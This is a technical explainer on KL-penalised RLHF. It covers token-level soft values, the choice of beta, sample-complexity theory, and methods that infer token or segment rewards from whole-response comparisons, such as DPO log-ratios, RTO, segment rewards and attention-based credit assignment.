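*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) writes the regularised objective in both forms and treats them as interchangeable. PPO implementations rely on the same equivalence when they subtract the penalty from each token's reward.

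Suppose A and B in the example start with the same token and C starts with a different one. The reference model picks the shared token with probability 0.9, and the optimal policy at $\beta=1$ picks it with probability 0.657, so the first-token divergence is 0.216 nats. After the shared token, the reference model chooses A two-thirds of the time and the optimal policy chooses it 42% of the time, for a divergence of 0.123 nats. The optimal policy reaches this second choice in only 65.7% of responses, so the total divergence is $0.216+0.657\times 0.123=0.297$ nats, as before.

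The KL penalty is an expectation over texts sampled from the policy, so a difference in next-token probabilities between the policy and the reference model adds nothing to the penalty if the policy never reaches that point. The penalty is summed over tokens, so it also grows with length. An average difference of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 0.2 nats over 20 tokens and 2 nats over 200, but each response receives only one score.

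### Solving the example one token at a time

A token-level policy has to choose its first token before it knows which response will result. It needs a value for unfinished text, and with a KL penalty the right one is the soft value $V^*(s)$, the largest expected reward minus future penalty that any policy can obtain from $s$. A second quantity, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the reward for choosing token $a$ plus the soft value of the resulting text. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, derive the solution by working backwards from the last step:

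$$V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta},\qquad \pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta}$$

This is the response-level solution applied to a single token, with $Q^*$ in place of the reward.

At $\beta=1$, the soft value after the token that A and B share is $\ln(\tfrac23 e^0+\tfrac13 e^1)\approx 0.45$, because the reference model continues to A with probability 2/3 and to B with probability 1/3. C's first token can lead only to C, so its soft value is 2. The weights of the two first tokens are $0.9\,e^{0.45}\approx 1.415$ and $0.1\,e^{2}\approx 0.739$. Dividing by their sum, 2.154, which is the same total as before, gives probabilities of 0.66 and 0.34. After the shared token, the policy chooses A with probability 0.42 and B with probability 0.58. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives 0.28 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.34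 for C, the same as the response-level solution.

The agreement holds for responses of any length. With a terminal reward, $e^{V^*(s)/\beta}$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over completions of $s$ sampled from the reference model. Averaging token by token gives the same result as averaging over whole responses, so the value at the prompt $x$ is always $e^{V^*(x)/\beta} = Z(x)$.

The soft value of 0.45 lies between the average reward of the reference model's completions, 0.33, and the reward of the best completion, 1. It approaches the average as $\beta$ grows and the maximum as $\beta$ shrinks, so $\beta$ also determines how optimistic the value of an unfinished response should be.

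Rafailov and colleagues use an equivalent convention that includes $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in $Q^*$. With it, they show that any language model's raw next-token scores, scaled by $\beta$, equal $Q^*$ for some token-level reward, although that reward may be erratic.

### The reference model as a prior

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret $\pi^*$ as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence for each response. Training the policy is then variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a family of distributions for the closest member. The regularised objective, divided by $\beta$, is the evidence lower bound.

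A program can sample from $\pi^*$ without any training. At $\beta=1$, subtracting the highest reward, 2, from every reward leaves the optimum unchanged. The factors $e^{r}$ then become 0.135 for A, 0.368 for B and 1 for C, so they can serve as probabilities. If the program draws responses from the reference model and keeps each with its probability, it will keep about 29% of the draws, and the kept responses will follow $\pi^*$ exactly. The method becomes wasteful when high-reward responses are rare.

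Korbak and colleagues use this view to explain what goes wrong without a penalty. If a single response has the highest reward, the policy with the highest expected reward always gives that response. In the example, it answers C every time. They call this distribution collapse and point out that better exploration or a perfect reward function would not prevent it. They cite work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code that found signs of it, such as repetitive or less fluent text.

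They describe the collapse for whole sequences because, they argue, language models have no notion of state. The token-level formulation does have states, but the policy still collapses, since without a penalty the best policy picks the highest-valued token at every step.

Korbak and colleagues argue for preserving the model's distribution even when someone needs only the best translation or summary, because the model's probabilities can show how uncertain it is, and its most likely output is often worse than one chosen by comparing many samples.

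They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They say that reward maximisation without a KL term degenerates, while some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work about as well as RLHF. Maximising the regularised objective and approximating $\pi^*$ rank all policies identically, so the argument rests on experiments rather than algebra. Later practice complicates it, because some recent work on reasoning models, Dymetman notes, drops the penalty as unnecessarily conservative. But those models can still lose diversity. Several studies that Dymetman cites found that training with automatically checked answers improved accuracy on a single attempt but reduced the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts, sometimes below that of the original model.

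Dymetman studies this loss for a reward that is 1 if an answer passes a check and 0 if it fails. Suppose B and C pass and A fails. Without a penalty, every mixture of B and C is equally good. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\pi^*$ approaches a mixture of 75% B and 25% C, which keeps the reference model's proportions of the two.

A real network may be unable to represent that mixture while avoiding A, and then a small $\beta$ can favour collapse. Dymetman compares two policies in a toy problem with three valid answers. One gives a valid answer 93% of the time and nearly keeps the reference proportions. The other gives a valid answer 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. For small enough $\beta$, the second policy has the higher objective, so a positive $\beta$ does not guarantee variety.

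A larger penalty can limit learning. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity kept falling without a KL penalty, and that adding one preserved some diversity but lowered training accuracy. This tradeoff can be worthwhile when the original model is already capable, but tying the policy to a weak model may prevent the policy from learning.

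Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view offers little help in choosing $\beta$. It also does not explain why, in one set of RLHF experiments, expected reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

### Choosing β during training

Ziegler and colleagues gave three purposes for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied, it keeps them within the range where the reward model is valid, and in their style tasks it formed part of the task itself. People judged only whether a continuation had the right style, and the penalty had to keep it coherent and on topic. (How well a KL penalty stops a policy from exploiting the reward model is a separate empirical question.)

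They found that a fixed $\beta$ made runs hard to compare. Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model. In some experiments, they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust $\beta$ after each update:

$$e_t=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

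The clip function limits the relative error $e_t$ to between −0.2 and 0.2. One of their experiments had a target of 8 nats for 24-token continuations, or a third of a nat per token. If the measured divergence were 8.8 nats, the error would be 0.1 and $\beta$ would rise by 1%. At 12 nats, the error would be 0.5, but the clip would reduce it to 0.2, and $\beta$ would rise by 2%. Doubling $\beta$ would take at least 35 updates, so one noisy measurement cannot change it much.

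In the three-response example, a target of 0.297 nats corresponds to $\beta=1$ and a target of 1.06 nats to $\beta=0.5$. The controller adjusts $\beta$ to match the target, but someone still has to choose the target and so decide how far the policy should move.

For pass-or-fail rewards, Dymetman proposes choosing a target pass rate instead of choosing $\beta$ directly. If the reference model passes with probability $p$, the optimal policy passes with probability $\mu=p\,e^{1/\beta}/(p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p)$. Raising the pass rate from 40% to 95% requires a $\beta$ of about 0.30.

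### How the penalty changes the amount of data needed

The penalty also affects how many rewards or comparisons a learner needs. Theorists usually study this in the bandit formulation and ask how many samples guarantee a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable objective value. Without a penalty, this number typically grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the permitted error requires four times as much data.

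*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proved that with a KL penalty, the number of samples needed to reach error $\epsilon$ can grow as $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ once $\epsilon$ is small enough. Halving the error then only doubles the data needed. The paper also proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can improve on this rate in general.

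The three-response example shows where the saving comes from. Suppose that at $\beta=1$ the learner estimates C's reward as 2.1 instead of 2 and adopts the optimal policy for that estimate. It loses about 0.0011 on the true objective. With an estimate of 2.2, it loses about 0.0047. Doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss because the objective is nearly flat around its maximum. Squared estimation errors shrink in inverse proportion to the number of samples, which gives the faster rate. Without a penalty, a small error can make the learner switch completely to a worse response, and the possible loss is proportional to the error.

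The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The true reward function belongs to a family that the learner knows in advance.
- Rewards are bounded.
- The reference model's responses are varied enough that two reward functions that agree on them cannot differ much elsewhere.
- The learner can compute the optimal policy exactly for any estimated reward.

The algorithm first collects rewards for the reference model's responses, trains an intermediate policy, and then collects rewards for that policy's responses. If the feedback consists of comparisons instead of scores, the bound gains a factor of $e^B$, where $B$ is the largest possible reward. For $B=5$, that factor is about 148.

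In a practical parallel to the second round of data, Ziegler and colleagues compared collecting all human labels at the start with collecting more as the policy changed. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the policy trained with continuing collection 71% of the time. For the style tasks, the two approaches worked about equally well. The experiment supports the idea that labels on the trained policy's own responses can be worth collecting, though it did not test the theorem's rate.

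Zhao and colleagues (2025) later removed the requirement on the reference model's coverage by adding a bonus for uncertain responses. Their bound on regret, the total shortfall from the best objective during learning, grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds $T$, whereas earlier bounds grew with $\sqrt{T}$.

Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, analyzed the simplest case, a fixed list of $K$ actions with no prompt. Ignoring other logarithmic factors, regret is at most about $K\log^2 T/\beta$ when the penalty is strong. When $\beta$ falls below about $\sqrt{K/T}$, regret returns to the usual $\sqrt{KT}$. These bounds are useless if every possible response is a separate action, because $K$ is then enormous. Results for language models need a reward family in which judging one response gives information about others.

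The penalty makes learning easier by changing the objective, and all the fast rates are for this penalised objective. Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with low regret on it may still do poorly on reward alone. Liu (2026) shows in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that a learner who uses the penalty only to find the highest-reward policy must make $\beta$ so small that the $1/\epsilon^2$ rate returns.

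A small $\beta$ also makes exploration harder. RLHF usually samples from the current policy without a bonus for trying something new. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proved that this approach can achieve logarithmic regret, because the penalty bounds the ratio between the optimal policy's probabilities and the reference model's. In *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026), Wang, Hong and Wang strengthened the guarantee for rich reward families, but their bound contains a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$. For rewards between 0 and 1, this factor is about 7 at $\beta=1$ and almost 500 million at $\beta=0.1$.

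Without a bonus for exploration, DPO can need a number of rounds exponential in $1/\beta$. Xie and colleagues constructed a problem with only two actions in which a version of DPO that collects new comparisons from its current policy can stay at least 1/8 below the optimum for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, or about 134,000 rounds at $\beta=0.01$. The reference model almost never samples the better action, so the learner receives no evidence in its favour. Adding an exploration bonus removed the exponential dependence.

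### Whether the bandit results apply to tokens

For a single response with a terminal reward, a bandit guarantee also applies to a model that writes token by token, because the bandit and token-level formulations have the same objective and optimal policy. But the guarantee assumes that the learner can compute the optimal policy exactly. To do this, a token-level model would need accurate soft values for every unfinished response it might write. PPO and similar algorithms only approximate the optimum, and the bandit theorems do not cover their approximation errors.

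Theorists have also studied token-level problems directly. Xie and colleagues' algorithm works for any process with deterministic transitions, including text generation. The number of samples it needs grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, which is faster growth than the best bandit rate, although they expected a tighter analysis to be possible for large $\beta$. The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues extends logarithmic regret to general MDPs, but with an additional dependence on the number of steps.

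Liu's bound for general MDPs is the sharpest, but it has little bearing on single responses. It applies when the learner knows the rewards but must learn the transitions by sampling. With $K$ state-action pairs and an effective horizon of $H$ steps, the learner needs about $KH^3/(\epsilon\max\{\epsilon,\beta\})$ samples when $\epsilon$ is small. When a language model writes one response, the transitions are known but the reward is unknown.

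Unknown transitions matter once a user or a tool can reply, because the response-level formula can then give wrong values. Suppose a message leads to a reply worth 2 or a reply worth 0, each with probability one half. At $\beta=1$, applying the formula to complete conversations would give the message a value of $\ln(\tfrac12 e^2+\tfrac12)\approx 1.43$. That calculation raises the probability of the better reply, which the policy cannot do. The correct soft value is the average, 1. Treating the conversation as one action would therefore make the policy choose risky messages too often.

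Random replies also weaken a guarantee about data from the reference model. With deterministic transitions, a fixed number of steps $H$ and rewards of at most 1 per step, the optimal policy makes no response more than $e^{H/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference model does. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, shows that the argument for this bound fails when transitions are random. A weaker guarantee remains, but events that matter to the optimal policy can be much rarer in the reference model's data, so learning from that data can require many more samples.

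## Inferring token and segment rewards from whole-response comparisons

Whole-response comparisons can train a reward model that scores single tokens or short segments, without labels for any of them. But the comparisons determine only the sum of the rewards in a response, so every method also needs a way to divide that sum among the tokens or segments. Divisions that lead to the same best policy can still differ in how easy they make that policy to learn.

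### Fitting a sum of token rewards

The formula that Christiano and colleagues used for video clips carries over to text. A reward model gives each token $y_t$ a reward $r(s_t,y_t)$, where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the earlier tokens, and the Bradley–Terry model compares the sums:

$$P(y^w\succ y^l)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t r(s^w_t,y^w_t)-\sum_t r(s^l_t,y^l_t)\Big)$$

A reward model can score individual tokens by applying its scalar head at every token, instead of only at the end marker, and summing the outputs. Each comparison then pushes up the reward of every token in the preferred response and pushes down the reward of every token in the other response, all by the same amount. If both responses begin with "It is", the pushes on those two tokens cancel. Tokens end up with different rewards only because some appear in losing responses more often than others and because the network generalizes from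 one text to similar texts.

Suppose the model has learned the correct total reward for "It is Sydney", −1.2. It could assign all of that to "Sydney", all of it to the end marker, or −0.3 to each of the four tokens. It could also add 5 to the reward for "It" and subtract 5 from the reward for whichever token comes next. The total is the same in every case, so the loss is too. A comparison with "It is Canberra", which scores 2.0, establishes that the rewards after "It is" must differ by 3.2 in total, but not how much of this difference belongs to the city's name and how much to the end marker.

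### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement-learning researchers call such changes potential-based shaping. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives a number, the potential, to each partial text and zero to each finished one, and define

$$r'(s_t,y_t)=r(s_t,y_t)+\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

When the rewards are summed over a response, every potential cancels except that of the prompt, so the total changes by $-\Phi(x)$, which is the same for all responses to prompt $x$. This constant doesn't affect comparisons between those responses or which policy is best. Rafailov and colleagues credit Ng and colleagues with proving in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policy. Adding 5 to the reward for "It" and subtracting 5 from the reward for the next token corresponds to a potential of 5 for the text that ends in "It" and 0 for all other text.

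The converse also holds for text. Suppose two token-reward functions predict the same preference for every pair of responses to a prompt. Each partial text has only one possible history, so the running difference between the two reward sums depends only on the text so far. Up to a constant, this difference is a potential that turns one reward function into the other. Whole-response comparisons therefore determine the token rewards only up to a choice of potential, and collecting more comparisons does not narrow that choice.

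The choice of potential still affects training. If the potential tracks how promising the text is so far, each token receives most of its credit immediately. If "It" instead receives an arbitrary reward of 5, a learner that estimates later rewards poorly will start too many answers with "It".

### Whether people judge reward or regret

The summed model assumes that people compare the total rewards of two pieces of behaviour. Rafailov and colleagues cite work by Bradley Knox and colleagues in which people instead compare regret, or how far each piece of behaviour fell short of the best possible behaviour. The models' predictions can differ. Suppose a simulated robot walks towards a prize in one video clip and away from it in another, but reaches it in neither. Both clips have a total reward of zero, but the second has more regret.

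The summed-reward and regret models always make the same prediction about two complete responses to the same prompt. The regret of a complete response is the best achievable value minus the response's total reward, and the best achievable value is the same for both responses, so it cancels. The models can differ on partial responses. In the three-response example, where A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, neither possible first token has earned any reward yet, so the summed model predicts an even split between them. But C's first token leads to a soft value of 2, while the token that A and B share leads to a soft value of 0.45. A judge who compared these soft values at $\beta=1$ would prefer C's first token with probability $\sigma(2-0.45)$, or about 82%.

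Knox's question therefore matters little for ordinary RLHF data, but it is important when collecting comparisons of unfinished responses. The equivalence also depends on deterministic transitions. Once a user or a tool can reply, a response may receive little reward through bad luck and still have zero regret.

### The token reward inside a language model

One division of the total follows from the KL-regularised optimum. Taking logarithms of the token-level formula for $\pi^*$, multiplying by $\beta$ and writing $Q^*$ as the token's reward plus the next soft value gives

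$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,y_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

The right-hand side is the token's own reward, shaped with the soft value as the potential. Rafailov and colleagues derived this in *From r to Q\**. We can therefore use the two models' probabilities for a token to calculate how much it improved the response's prospects.

The table applies this to the three-response example at $\beta=1$.

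| Token | Reward | Soft value before | Soft value after | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first token of A and B | 0 | 0.7675 | 0.4528 | −0.31 |
| first token of C | 0 | 0.7675 | 2 | +1.23 |
| token that completes A | 0 | 0.4528 | 0 | −0.45 |
| token that completes B | 1 | 0.4528 | 0 | +0.55 |

C's first token receives a reward of 1.23 because choosing it guarantees the best response. The rest of C receives zero because no choices remain after that token. The log-ratios add up to −0.77 for A, 0.23 for B and 1.23 for C. Each sum equals the response's original reward minus the soft value of the prompt.

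With these rewards, a policy can be optimal while choosing each token by its immediate reward alone. Multiplying each first token's reference probability by $e$ raised to its log-ratio gives $0.9\,e^{-0.31}\approx 0.66$ and $0.1\,e^{1.23}\approx 0.34$, the optimal probabilities. In the LessWrong exchange about marking tokens, nostalgebraist objected that crediting each token only with its immediate reward would break OpenAI's method. That approach would work if the total reward were divided this way, but computing the log-ratios requires the optimal policy, which training is supposed to find.

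DPO offers an approximation that uses log-ratios as the token rewards. Substituting these into the summed Bradley–Terry formula cancels the soft value of the prompt and leaves the ordinary DPO loss, although the original DPO paper derived that loss by treating the response as one action. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that this form excludes no preferences, because for any token reward, some policy's log-ratios produce exactly the same preference probabilities.

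In principle, log-ratios remove the ambiguity. Next-token probabilities must sum to 1 after every partial text, so a potential of 5 after "It" is impossible because it would multiply the probability of every possible next token by $e^{-5}$. If a policy's totals are right for all possible responses to a prompt, only one set of token log-ratios is consistent with them. But a dataset usually contains only two responses to a prompt, and the loss constrains only the gap between their totals. Every language model is the optimal policy for some token reward, however odd, so the algebra alone does not show that DPO finds a sensible one.

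Limited direct evidence suggests that a model can learn token-level rewards from whole-response comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on Reddit summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary from 38k to 250k and "entry level" to "management", and computed each token's reward from its log-ratio. The model gave low rewards to the false statements, and the rewards for the other tokens barely changed. They describe this as a qualitative observation that needs larger studies.

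Beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the most likely ones, also provides an indirect test of the log-ratios. In theory, searching for the partial response that the optimal policy makes most likely is the same as searching for the one with the highest reward plus soft value. Keeping five candidates raised the DPO model's win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15%. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell.

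Token log-ratios can also be unstable. *Se-DPO* (2026) ranked tokens by the size of their implicit reward throughout a DPO run. The rankings moved closer to the final one over time, but the top fifth of tokens at earlier checkpoints only partly overlapped with the final top fifth. The fine-tuning method may matter too. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) considers LoRA, which saves memory by training small additions to a frozen model and so keeps the policy near the reference. The log-ratios are then small everywhere, and rescaling them into credit weights can spread credit almost evenly or concentrate it on a few arbitrary tokens.

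### Reinforced Token Optimization

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, turned the log-ratios into a training signal. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a model $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$ on comparisons with DPO. It then returns to the supervised fine-tuned model and trains that with PPO, paying the following reward for each token:

$$r_t=\beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}-\beta_2\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

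The first term is the DPO model's implicit reward and the second is the usual KL penalty. At the last token, RTO adds the score of an ordinary response-level reward model. In the main experiments, $\beta_1$ was 0.05, $\beta_2$ was 0.01, and the response-level score had a weight of 1.

Zhong and colleagues report that the response-level score helps to prevent extremely long and extremely short responses. One reason a DPO reward may produce them is that the average log-ratio can change sign as the policy changes. On text from the reference model, the log-ratio is negative on average, because its mean is minus a KL divergence. At the start of training, when the policy is still the reference model, each additional token therefore slightly lowers the total reward on average, which favours short responses. If the policy moves close to the DPO model, the average becomes positive, which favours long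 responses.

The experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons, and a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed baseline model. The AlpacaEval 2 scores in the table are corrected for length and the Arena-Hard scores for style, since AI judges tend to favour long answers.

| Training | When the DPO reward arrives | Response-level reward model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
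|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | – | 13.2 | 9.2 |
| DPO | – | – | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| PPO | – | 8B | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO | at every token | 1B | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| Semi-RTO | at the end of each sentence | 1B | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| DDPO | at the end of the response | 1B | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RS-PPO | at every token, with the sum subtracted at the end | 1B | 27.5 | 19.2 |

RTO beat PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 on Arena-Hard, and it matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data. But the two runs differed in more than the timing of rewards. PPO's only learned reward came from a response-level model with 8 billion parameters, while RTO combined the DPO model with a response-level model of 1 billion, so the two runs optimised different total rewards. Each run initialised its critic from its response-level model, so RTO's critic was much smaller. The learning rates also differed.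 RTO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 is smaller against SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model or reinforcement learning, than against PPO. SimPO scored 25.5 on AlpacaEval 2 but only 14.5 on Arena-Hard.

The other runs in the table provide cleaner comparisons. DDPO uses RTO's rewards but gives them all at the end marker. Each response gets the same total reward, so in theory the best policy is the same, yet DDPO scored 5.9 points lower than RTO on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.2 lower on Arena-Hard. This is good evidence that the timing of rewards affects what PPO learns.

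RS-PPO gives the DPO reward at each token and subtracts the sum of those rewards at the end, so the learned total is just the 1B model's score. This is potential-based shaping, with the running sum of DPO rewards as the potential. RS-PPO did about as well as RTO, so Zhong and colleagues conclude that the DPO model helps mainly by shaping the reward and hardly at all by changing the total. The comparison lacks a run that gives the 1B model's score at the end and uses no DPO reward, so some of RS-PPO's lead over PPO could come from the change of reward model or critic.

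PPO may also have been a weak baseline. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4 compared pairs of models on their summaries of 100 Reddit posts. It preferred RTO's summaries to PPO's 67% of the time, but it also preferred the original fine-tuned model's to PPO's 59% of the time. PPO had apparently made the model worse. RTO's win rate against the version with delayed rewards was also 67%, so its success did not depend entirely on PPO's poor performance.

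### Rewards for segments

A token is often a fragment of a word, and its contribution may depend on what comes next. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, therefore rewarded segments, which are short runs of tokens that each form a unit of meaning. A new segment begins whenever the entropy of the fine-tuned model's next-token distribution, a measure of its spread, exceeds 1.75. They use entropy because the next token is usually easy to predict inside a phrase and harder to predict at the start of a new one. Some segments have up to about twenty tokens.

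The reward model scores each segment, and the Bradley–Terry formula compares responses by the average of their segment scores, not the sum. Yin and colleagues chose the average because preferred responses in their data seemed to have better segments on the whole. PPO then divides each segment's reward evenly among its tokens and maximises the sum of the rewards.

Switching from an average to a sum creates a new ambiguity. Adding 1 to every segment's reward raises every average by 1, which leaves every comparison unchanged, but it also gives the policy 1 more reward for each additional segment. The shaping argument doesn't cover this case, because the change can alter which policy is best. The method therefore needs a zero point, which it sets by rescaling each reward using the mean and standard deviation typical for that position in a response. It estimates both by regression on the logarithm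 of the relative position.

This rescaling was essential. The full method scored 31.1 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, while the version without any rescaling scored 19.6 and gave longer answers. Using a single mean and standard deviation for all segments gave 17.3, so setting the average reward to zero is not enough, and the adjustment for position evidently matters.

The main experiments trained a separate reward model for each type of text unit and then ran PPO with it. The table gives length-controlled scores for AlpacaEval 2 and uncorrected win rates for Arena-Hard.

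| Unit rewarded | Phi-3-mini, AlpacaEval 2 | Phi-3-mini, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.9 | 25.1 | 16.3 | 10.4 |
| Response | 27.1 | 31.3 | 21.2 | 18.7 |
| Sentence | 25.6 | 32.8 | – | – |
| Segment | 31.1 | 34.0 | 25.1 | 30.4 |
| Token | 27.8 | 27.2 | 23.8 | 26.0 |

Segment rewards did best in every column, but finer rewards were not always better than a single score for the whole response. On Arena-Hard, token rewards scored 7.3 points higher than response rewards with Llama-3-8B but 4.1 points lower with Phi-3-mini. The sentence results need some care because the program also split the text at commas and colons, so many of its "sentences" were clauses.

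Two hybrid runs with Phi-3-mini separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of reward timing. In one, the segment reward model gave only one score, at the end of each response. This run scored 27.2 on AlpacaEval 2, almost the same as a run with an ordinary response-level model, so the segment model was no better at judging whole responses. Like RS-PPO, this run suggests that the benefit comes from when the rewards arrive.

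In the other hybrid run, an ordinary response-level reward model scored the text at each segment boundary. Training lowered the starting model's result from 18.9 to 14.4 and shortened its average answer from 1,473 characters to 691. Rashid and colleagues had proved that the usual loss leaves scores for partial text unconstrained, and this run shows how much optimising such scores with PPO can harm a model.

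### Dividing up an existing score

Other methods keep the ordinary reward model and then divide its score among the tokens. In 2024 Alex Chan and colleagues proposed using the reward model's attention weights to do this, an approach now known as ABC. A transformer computes each hidden state as a mixture of information from earlier positions, and the attention weights determine how much each position contributes. The weights are never negative and sum to 1. For example, if the four tokens of "It is Sydney" (including the end marker) had weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, the score of −1.2 would be divided into −0.12, −0.12, −0.72 and −0.24.

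ABC adds little computation because the reward model already computes the attention weights. The total reward for each response stays the same, so the best policy does too. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object that attention may not reflect what a token contributed to the score. A reward model can attend strongly to a word only because that word helps determine what the next one refers to.

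Chen and colleagues also question whether finer rewards are better. People judge claims, instructions and tone, which usually take at least a sentence to express. Their comparisons are also noisy, and extracting token rewards from them may amplify the noise. S2T-RLHF therefore divides the score first among sentences and then among tokens.

To estimate a sentence's influence, the method replaces it with several variants and records the changes in the reward model's score and in the sentence's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A regression then finds the direction of change in the embedding that affects the score most. Each sentence's share of the credit depends on how well its direction aligns with a weighted combination of all the sentences' directions. The weights come from a formula based on Nash bargaining, a standard rule in game theory for dividing a gain fairly.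 The formula is meant to keep one sentence from getting nearly all the credit. Within each sentence, a small network assigns the tokens positive weights that sum to 1. Training updates this network along with the policy, while the reward model stays fixed.

The experiments used a 2B reward model to train Gemma-2-9B on HH-RLHF, a dataset that compares answers on helpfulness and harmlessness. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and a larger reward model from the same family as the training one, then compared S2T-RLHF's answers with those of each rival. SCAR, one of the rivals, divides the score using Shapley values, which measure each token's average marginal contribution.

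| Rival | GPT-4o-mini: S2T wins / loses | 7B reward model: S2T wins / loses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with one score per response | 53.0% / 36.5% | 51.1% / 39.5% |
| ABC | 51.5% / 38.0% | 48.7% / 43.8% |
| SCAR | 48.1% / 43.1% | 45.8% / 44.1% |
| Sentence shares only | 54.5% / 35.4% | 49.5% / 44.6% |
| Token shares only | 48.6% / 41.6% | 52.2% / 43.5% |

S2T-RLHF won every comparison, though narrowly against SCAR. The last two rows only partly support the idea that sentences are the right unit. The token-only version came closer to the full method when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, but the sentence-only version came closer when the 7B reward model was. The training runs give more support to the argument about noise. At high learning rates, token-only training was more likely to become unstable early, while sentence shares remained comparatively stable. The full method also moved the policy furthest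 from the reference model, so some of its gain may come from that larger change rather than from better credit assignment.

Methods that divide a response's score into positive shares cannot give a mistake a negative reward if the whole response scores well, whereas log-ratios can. If the answer that explains a treaty well but gets its date wrong has a good overall score, the date may earn less than the explanation, but its reward is still positive. In S2T-RLHF, the shares scale the advantage of the whole response, so if the response did better than expected, training makes even the wrong date more likely.

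### How well implicit rewards generalise

RTO takes its token rewards from a policy's probabilities, and there is evidence that such implicit rewards transfer poorly to new wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of reward models with the same starting model, data and loss. One model in each pair was explicit, with a scalar head, and the other was implicit, using the log-ratio of the whole response.

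In a controlled test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred responses were four ways of agreeing, and the rejected ones were four ways of disagreeing. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Training had therefore taught the implicit models to rank the paraphrases backwards.

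Explicit and implicit reward models generalise differently because they compute rewards differently. An explicit model applies a scalar head to a hidden state, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings, so raising one response's score also raises the scores of its paraphrases. An implicit model's reward depends on next-token probabilities, which sum to one, so training that makes "Yes" a more likely first word can make "Absolutely" less likely. Razin and colleagues proved that, for one-token responses and fixed hidden states, an implicit model's accuracy on tokens absent from training stays at 50%, while an explicit model can do better if its hidden states are well organised.

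They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. The models had to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models could not generate a single one, yet they recognised them with 99.3% accuracy, slightly above the explicit models' 98.0%.

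In more realistic tests with six models of up to 8 billion parameters, implicit rewards were again less reliable when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses, but they matched or outperformed explicit rewards when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code. In the *RMGAP* benchmark of varied preferences, an implicit reward from an 8B DPO model averaged 55.4% accuracy on pairs, barely above chance, compared with 61.9% to 70.0% for three explicit models of about the same size. The models were trained differently, so the gap may have causes other than the type of reward.

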